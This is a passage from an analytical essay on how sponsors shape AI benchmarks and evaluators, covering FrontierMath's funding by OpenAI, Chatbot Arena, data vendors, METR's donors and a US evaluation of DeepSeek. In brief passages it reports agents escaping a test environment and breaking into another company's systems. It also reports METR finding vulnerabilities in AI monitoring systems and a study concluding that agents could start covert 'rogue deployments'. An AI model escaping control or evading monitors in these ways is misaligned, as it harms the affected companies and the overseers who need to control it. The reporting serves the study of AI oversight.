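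The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch concedes that it could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians were never told. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them. Someone who wrote problems to help warn the public about dangerous AI abilities might well have refused to write them for a company trying to build those abilities.

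Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians. He added that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the material. This didn't satisfy Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted OpenAI to say how far it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

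### What the access was worth

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that access to the problems and answers could help a developer even if it never trains on them. A company with its own copy can score each experimental version of a model on very hard problems and keep the changes that raise the score. A rival that has to wait for Epoch to test its finished model learns much less.

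OpenAI denied doing either. An OpenAI employee said that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all", according to a statement quoted by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. He said the company had downloaded the problems long after it finalized its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce. The denial is specific, but outsiders can't check it.

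Epoch couldn't check OpenAI's figure at the time either. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set, which was unfinished. In April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Epoch ran its own test and got a much lower score of about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch's view that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing, and that the difference might also reflect the problems used, since OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 and Epoch used 290. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model.

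The gap therefore shows how much the 25 per cent score depended on conditions that OpenAI had chosen for itself. It doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. If anything, it suggests that the model hadn't memorised the solutions, because OpenAI held the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far more than 10 per cent.

The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout set was a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he points out that OpenAI has the statements of the 50 problems, so if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI can pay others to do the same. Other developers don't have this opportunity. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch's unflattering result in April suggests that he was too pessimistic, although OpenAI already had most of the problems in that test. His objection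 to the holdout set is sound, but he offers no evidence that OpenAI paid for solutions.

The set is also small. To look for favouring, Epoch could compare a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250. If the model's true success rate is 25 per cent on both, the standard error of the difference is

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)] ≈ 0.067

Chance alone will often produce a gap of several points, and a gap must exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. An unfair advantage of 10 points could therefore easily go undetected.

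### Correcting the test

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has since largely disclosed its arrangement with OpenAI. Its benchmark pages state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and others now include this notice when they republish the data, as in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It gives amounts for most donations but none for these commercial contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on any one developer.

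OpenAI then commissioned a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, it had 50 research-level problems, with two made public and 20 kept in a private holdout. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. A corrected edition followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Tier 4 now has 43 problems.

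OpenAI appears among Epoch's clients for this audit, so it paid to correct a test on which its own models compete. The corrections don't seem to have helped it in particular. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose generally while the rankings stayed much the same. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that gives the exact wrong answer in the old answer key may have seen the key. Epoch could compare how often OpenAI's models and their rivals gave those wrong answers.

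OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. That score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Even if all seven problems deleted from Tier 4 came from the holdout, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Leaked solutions to the other problems can't explain that result. This conclusion assumes that OpenAI never obtained solutions to the holdout, including during the audit it paid for.

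### Did OpenAI's norms shape the problems?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the topics, the problems or the scoring rule. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it found OpenAI, and that the investor Nat Friedman had already paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* says the organization chose mathematics because a hard test would clarify how well AI can solve novel reasoning problems. If this account is right, any influence OpenAI had came mainly from choosing to fund a test that already suited it. But OpenAI also supplied "technical expertise", and Epoch's statement doesn't explain what that involved.

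FrontierMath contains norms, whoever they came from. A model must submit an answer that a program can check, often a whole number or a formula, and it gets either one point or none. It can therefore earn the point with a lucky guess based on a bad argument, or lose it through a slip in the last line of an original proof. Models can also run code and use up to a million tokens (the short pieces of text they process) on each problem, which helps those that work by long calculation.

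Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot of a later Epoch project, the Open Problems series, which consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board judges how notable they are. A computer must still be able to verify every solution, so that nobody has to read each AI-written proof. Epoch thus kept the same norm under a different funder, which suggests that the preference for checkable answers came from Epoch or from the amount of work the alternatives would take. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI later paid for work on a verifier for that series too.

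The result still depends heavily on what counts as frontier mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. A company that wants to show its model has mastered research mathematics would naturally prefer to quote its Tier 4 score, though both scores can be correct.

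### Developers that supply the models

A test can also depend on developers that don't fund it. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. If model A has score *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has score *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected chance that A wins is

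1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. Willison (2025) reports in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using the ranking to judge billions of dollars of investment.

The Arena needs popular models to attract visitors, and developers want good scores and the visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

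Choosing the best of many scores produces a gain even when all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will appear about 20 points better than it is. More votes reduce the chance variation, so the gain shrinks. In their reply, Arena's operators estimate the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That would raise the chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50 to 51.6 per cent. The operators also say that fresh votes eventually remove the gain, and they dismiss the critics' estimate of more than 100 points as the product of a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

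The operators also say that private tests help developers find their best models, as a good benchmark should. That is fair when one version really is better, but "better" here means more popular with Arena voters, and fresh votes won't correct for this. A developer that tries 27 styles of answer can find out which one voters like, whether or not it is more accurate. Private testing therefore favours particular companies and also strengthens a built-in norm, the voters' taste, because the developers with the most tests can learn that taste most thoroughly.

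Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. The operators objected that the paper gave open models only 8.8 per cent when the true share was 40.9 per cent. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues count 41 fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent, close to the operators' figure. OpenAI's and Google's shares are large on either count.

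The researchers trained models with different amounts of Arena data to measure how much it helps. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. Arena is right about that, but the result still makes it hard to argue that the data has no competitive value.

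The researchers also report that the site had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, although the official list named only 47. Of the 205, 64 per cent were open. The site no longer matches a retired model against new opponents, which can make the model's score unreliable.

The critics had interests too, which they disclose in the paper. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. The Arena responds that it helped Cohere test nine private models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had launched private versions for the study, to measure how much multiple submissions help, so the number is weak evidence of how the Arena normally treated smaller companies.

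The two sides also disagree about how secret the policy was. The Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. After the criticism, it said it would mark retired models, label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, and state explicitly that any provider could test several versions. It did not accept the researchers' main demand, that developers should be unable to withdraw a score after submitting a model. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" and doesn't name Meta.

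The Arena has since become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and that September began selling evaluations to customers including AI laboratories. It now has a financial reason to please some of the developers it ranks, so its incentives differ from those it had for most of the period that Singh and colleagues studied.

### Selling both the training data and the test

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and then rank those developers' models. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, use Scale AI as their main example. The firm runs private leaderboards called SEAL, and its website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was evaluating their models. Such a firm might design tests that suit its clients, but Bansal and Maini focus more on a bias that could arise even if everyone acts in good faith. The same experts may write example answers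 for training and later judge the results, and they would then tend to prefer models that had learned to answer as they do.

To test this idea, the researchers had two AI models stand in for the experts at two imaginary firms. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 requests, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which answers were better.

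| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge voted for the copy trained on its own answers more often than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude. Both figures come from the same 93-vote difference between the judges, divided by different totals, so they aren't separate findings. If the copy trained on Claude's answers really was much better, GPT-4o was biased and Claude was right, but if the copies were equally good, almost all the bias was Claude's. Independent human ratings would have settled which was true.

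The experiment also uses AI judges in place of human experts, and AI judges are known to rate their own style more highly. People in a real firm would disagree among themselves, and the firm could assign different people to training and judging. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. Their study therefore makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it has distorted any commercial leaderboard.

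### Private from whom?

Many benchmark makers, like MLCommons, keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. They propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

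FrontierMath exposes a gap in this proposal. Its problems were hidden from the public and OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI had most of them. That is arguably worse for a fair comparison than publishing everything, which would at least give all developers the same opportunity to cheat. Secrecy protects a ranking only if it applies to every company in it. Even then, testing a model through a company's own servers means sending the company the questions, which it could record.

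The proposal would also keep private some norms that should be public. Truong and colleagues treat the rule for combining individual results into a total score as part of the test's content, which they would keep private. They draw on economic models in which hiding the weights forces developers to spread their effort over several abilities. That may well discourage gaming, but in setting the weights, a test's makers also decide how much one harm matters compared with another. If the weights stay secret, a reader can know what a test sets out to measure without knowing what its sponsor thinks is important. Publishing the weights and hiding only the questions and answers would protect the test almost as well.

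### When a developer judges the yardstick

A developer can also influence testing by deciding which tests are still worth using. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having programmers screen the tasks in an earlier academic benchmark, 500 of which were kept. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the test and published an audit, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

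The criticism seems right, and Epoch independently rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. But the choice of tasks to audit was one-sided. Auditing tasks that models fail uncovers checks that are too strict, and correcting those raises scores. Checks that are too lenient are mostly in tasks that models pass, which this part of the audit didn't cover.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a former OpenAI supplier. In June 2025, after Meta invested in Scale, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down their work together. There is no sign that the past relationship affected the recommendation, which lasted only five months. Still, a company this influential can choose when to retire a test, and other developers then have to follow or explain why they still use a discredited benchmark.

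OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is a counterexample to the suspicion that developers build tests to win them. Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI published the result. The test covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

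OpenAI published GDPval results in which its own models did not come first, which suggests it did not design the test to favour them. One result can't rule out favouring in other tests, and admitting a loss may make later wins more convincing. By December OpenAI was citing GDPval as evidence of its new GPT-5.2's ability. But OpenAI neither changed the tasks nor withheld the results, as a sponsor that wanted a flattering ranking could have done.

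The result doesn't show whether the sponsor's norms are built into the test, because a rival can win under a norm that the sponsor chose. OpenAI started with the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, then picked the mostly desk-based occupations in them with the highest total wages. This method leaves out unpaid care for a relative, however valuable it is. That choice makes sense for a company that hopes to sell AI to employers, but a health ministry or a charity might have begun with the services that people most need and can't get.

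The judges' priorities mattered too. OpenAI reported that Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as the layout of documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Judges who cared less about layout might have put GPT-5 first.

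## Do foundation-funded evaluators adopt their funders' view of risk?

Foundations fund many of the outside evaluators that test the most advanced models, and critics say these evaluators share their funders' preoccupation with catastrophic risks. Foundations usually don't own any of the models being tested, so their influence is more likely to affect which dangers a test covers than which model scores best.

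*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

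If twenty evaluators each drew one of ten funders at random, the chance of a single funder ending up with half of them would be less than 1 in 10,000, so luck would be a poor explanation for such a result. But real funders have very different budgets, and one that held half of all the money might well support half of the evaluators even if it chose them at random. Unless the random draws account for budgets, concentration beyond chance could reflect one funder's wealth, the small number of foundations interested in AI, or a shared belief about what needs testing.

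The map also includes only the ties that evaluators or funders disclose. True concentration is higher than measured if the undisclosed grants come from the same large funders, and lower if they come from many small donors. A foundation that publishes a database of its grants reveals each payment to an evaluator, whereas a company can keep its funding confidential by contract, as OpenAI initially did with FrontierMath. The map may therefore make philanthropy look more important, relative to companies, than it is.

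### METR's money and access

The world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The best known include METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models. Another is Transluce, which investigates incidents and makes software for analysing what agents do. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as an independent nonprofit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind AEF-1.

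METR has recently become much richer. CNBC (2026) reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a commitment may cover several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. Still, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so $71 million is more than $1.4 million for each of them. METR's *Updates* lists uses for the money, including studies of autonomous capabilities and of AI systems that improve themselves, risk assessments, and investigations of incidents.

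METR lists a mix of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. Others, such as Longview Philanthropy, are closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they will do the most good. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It was once less strict about employees. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

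METR also declined payment for its work on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. CNBC reports that two METR employees and a contractor helped write the public account of the incident.

But METR can't do much of its work without the companies' help. They let it use their models for free, which would otherwise be a large expense, and sometimes give it access to models that nobody outside the company has seen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine assessments between March 2023 and early April 2025. Seven were partnerships with the developer. The other two, done without any company's involvement, were of DeepSeek models, which anyone could download. METR has disclosed that these arrangements encourage a "cordial relationship" with AI companies, as NPR reports, and that some people working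 on one assessment had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

Access also determines how thorough a test can be. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release but got four. AEF-1 says that evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

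This dependence gives an evaluator a reason to favour a developer by going easy on it, but not to prefer tests for catastrophe over tests for discrimination. To explain that preference, one has to look at the donors.

### The network of donors and staff

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum had just asked AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman doubted that its own members qualified. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between all three.

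One of the people Bak-Coleman names is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and a Georgetown University centre with effective altruist funding. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and says his map is not exhaustive. He also says he made the graphics with extensive help from AI, and asks readers to report errors.

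In a field this small, some of these ties are unavoidable. Twelve organisations form 66 possible pairs, and one person who has worked for three of them connects three pairs. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Bak-Coleman would need a similar map of another specialised field to show that AI evaluators are unusually closely connected.

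But his argument doesn't really depend on that. He takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every tie would trust an assessment materially less. He then asks how readers would feel about an evaluator of oil companies whose donors had made their money in oil. Many would trust it less, so by METR's standard he has identified a conflict of interest. He hasn't shown that it changed any test result, and he says public trust matters as well as actual influence.

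The network could influence evaluations in two ways, which Bak-Coleman conflates. Donors who own shares in AI companies might want those companies to look good, or donors who fear an AI catastrophe might want tests for it. Only that fear would explain a skewed choice of topics.

It is also hard to tell which results the financial interest favors. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about what a model can do often suit its developer, because a system that can plan an attack must be very capable. A shareholder might therefore welcome alarming results from a hacking test but dislike results showing that the model disobeys its owners. Evaluators can also have a stake in the industry. Epoch AI's *Support Us* says the institute keeps some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

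SaferAI scores companies on their safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The ranking is weak evidence of favouritism, since Anthropic may just have better practices than its rivals, and the downgrades are evidence against simple favouritism. A second organisation would have to apply the same criteria to settle the question.

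The newsletter also estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of tracked AI safety funding comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This estimate may be unreliable, because the newsletter gives $336 million as the total both for AI safety alone and for all the funder's causes. Holden Karnofsky, one of Coefficient Giving's founders, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president. The newsletter found no evidence that these ties had directly influenced any grant.

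### Which harms get tested

The charge about topics is that foundation money pushes evaluators towards catastrophic risk and that other harms get less attention as a result. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim. METR's stated mission is to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and most of the projects on its 2026 spending list concern autonomous AI. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, described risks that could "threaten billions of lives" when it called for more demanding tests of AI agents. It stated its priorities openly, where anyone seeking a grant could read them.

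It is harder to say whether other harms get less attention as a result. The best data come from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for tests of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It also checked joint evaluations by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons. Their exclusion is evidence that evaluators divide the work by subject.

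Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant the report mentioned no evaluation, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail to make sense of the results. The table shows the developers' average scores in the third quarter of four successive years.

| Subject | 2022 (4 models) | 2023 (12 models) | 2024 (22 models) | 2025 (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
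| Sensitive content | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| Environmental costs | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Data and moderation labour | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Reporting on the environment has clearly collapsed. Reporting on bias fell and then partly recovered, and privacy was never well covered. There are few models, and different companies released models in each quarter, so only the large changes mean much. The scores measure how fully a company described its tests, not how good the tests were.

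Outside sources scored far higher, with an average of 2.64 against 0.77 for the developers. The comparison is unfair to the developers, because Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside studies by searching for these subjects. An outside study that ignored bias would never have entered the set, whereas a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. Still, the figures show that there is a substantial body of careful outside work on bias. Even if effective altruist money has drawn evaluators away from discrimination, others still study it. Outsiders hardly cover labour at all. Much of the necessary information is available only from developers, and just 8 per cent of their reports mention the subject.

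Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and none of their explanations involved foundations. One from a for-profit developer said that bias was not a priority "given the current political climate" and was "something we downplay". Another said that companies left out environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. One explained that companies mostly run such tests when they help to sell the product or when a regulation requires them. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are. But developers run most of the evaluations in system cards, so their priorities probably affect the overall mix of evaluations more than any donor's do.

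Foundation money may have more influence on which outside tests happen before a model's release. The outside studies of bias that Reuel and colleagues collected appeared after release, when a bad result could embarrass a company but couldn't delay the launch. METR and SecureBio often test models before release. Donors pay for this work, but companies decide who gets early access, and a company that already plans safeguards against biological weapons and hacking has an obvious use for outside tests of those dangers. So donors and companies reinforce each other's priorities, even without coordinating.

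### Whether catastrophe deserves priority

The evaluators' best defence is that their donors may be right. Suppose $10 million can buy either tests for loss of control or an audit of medical chatbots that give some groups of patients worse advice. The audit will almost certainly save 100 lives. If the tests reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, they save 1,000 lives on average and are the better purchase. If they reduce it by only one in 100 million, they save 10 lives on average and the audit is better. No experiment can currently distinguish between these two probabilities.

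Whoever chooses the tests must therefore rely on arguments about how AI is likely to develop and how much testing would help. A funder who finds these arguments convincing isn't acting in bad faith, but people who disagree about the probabilities will often still disagree after seeing all the available data. Bak-Coleman, for instance, refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity. If he ran a foundation, its evaluators would probably study something else. The calculation also counts only deaths, and people who think unfair treatment or loss of privacy is wrong even when nobody dies would want it to include those harms too.

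The donors' claim that agents might act outside their instructions is now less speculative, because METR and OpenAI have documented agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company. The incident was far less serious than a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and the probability of such a catastrophe remains almost as uncertain as before. But the incident supports spending more on studying how agents escape control, which also matters for ordinary security.

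Defenders can also argue that a dollar usually does more good where few others are spending. This was a reason to fund work on catastrophic risk when hardly anyone tested for it. It is a weaker reason now that METR has $71 million in commitments and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to expand their work with outside evaluators. Going by the figures in the table, a donor looking for neglected subjects in 2026 might choose the working conditions of data labellers.

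Evaluators also face the opposite complaint. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who wants to prevent human extinction, accuses Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute of consistently avoiding the subject of extinction, although many of their employees and funders care about it. This is no longer fair to METR, which says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. But the complaint is evidence against the view that evaluators simply repeat their donors' beliefs, because it shows that some of the people who hold those beliefs most strongly think the evaluators are too timid.

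### Unwelcome results

A sponsor's influence should also show up in what evaluators find. Nobody has produced evidence that a foundation edited an evaluator's results, and METR regularly publishes findings that are unwelcome to AI companies. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities both times. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

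These results are good evidence that METR doesn't flatter the companies it depends on for access. They are little evidence of whether it adopts its donors' view of risk, because someone who donates out of fear of losing control of AI would expect these results. A result that the donors would not have expected would be a better test.

METR's randomised trial of 2025 comes closer. It compared how long experienced programmers took on tasks with and without AI tools, in open-source projects they already knew well. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, although they thought it was speeding them up. METR published the result prominently, although it embarrassed companies that sold coding assistants and was awkward for people who expected AI to accelerate its own development very soon.

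METR called the result a snapshot of early 2025 in one particular setting, and it should not be taken to describe AI tools now. By early 2026 the experiment had become harder to run. Many programmers were using agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). If a programmer spends an hour supervising three agents that each finish a different task, the time for each task could be counted as 60 minutes or 20. METR is changing the design and looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of agents' records of their work.

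The study's result shows no sign of pressure from donors, but METR could measure the programmers' time honestly and still let its view of risk determine what it measured. It ran the trial because it wanted early warning that AI was beginning to automate AI research, which many people in the field see as a path to losing control. A trade union might have studied whether AI made the same programmers' work more tiring, or whether their employers cut jobs.

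### Selection or influence

METR's history suggests that it did not learn this view of risk from its large donors. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and by September 2023 it was publishing proposals to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project in 2024. However, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the parent organisation had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. That grant could have helped the work survive, but the researchers had presumably chosen the subject before they applied for it.

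METR's recent growth followed the same order. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI and asked donors for about $5 million for each main line of work. The $71 million followed in 2026. Meanwhile, METR had gained donors outside the effective altruism network, such as Pew and Packard, and its subject stayed the same. If the older donors had imposed that subject, one might expect it to change a little as their share of the budget fell. This continuity fits better with donors of several kinds choosing an organisation whose priorities they already liked.

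METR's norms are mostly its own, by the test of imagining a different sponsor. If a consumer agency funded the same people, they would probably still want to study loss of control. But a consumer agency would have funded other people, and an organisation that tests for unfair lending decisions might now have $71 million.

It is harder to see what happens to those who don't receive grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, who asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was refused. He wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not a neutral witness, and the funder may have had good reasons. But a refusal like this can end a line of work without anyone altering a report. The newsletter also quotes a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from May 2026 about the "strategy-driven creation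 of new grantees". When a funder identifies a gap and recruits founders to fill it, the new organisation starts with the funder's priorities.

Evaluators probably still anticipate donors' wishes to some extent, since METR's progress reports combine research news with appeals for funds. Public records can't show how often this affects which projects they choose. Coefficient Giving could make its selection of grantees easier to judge by publishing the subjects of the proposals it turns down. The evidence so far suggests that selection explains most of the tilt towards catastrophic risk, and there is little sign that donors have changed what evaluators report.

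By choosing which tests to fund, a foundation can spread its priorities beyond its own grantees. Open Philanthropy noted that the British and American AI safety institutes used benchmarks it had funded, including LAB-Bench (biology research) and Cybench (hacking), to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave Apart Research $200,000 for tests of manipulation by AI, intended for the European AI Office. The officials were free to use other tests, but good ones take time and money to build, and foundations had already paid for these.

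## What happens when the sponsor is a state?

Like a foundation, a government can pay for tests, but it can also write an evaluator's mandate, decide what its own departments buy and bar systems that fail from the market. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have all used some of these powers to influence what AI tests cover. They chose different norms, built them into different parts of the test and differed in how openly they announced them.

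### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published in September, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's models on almost all of them, and DeepSeek's models were much easier to turn against their users.

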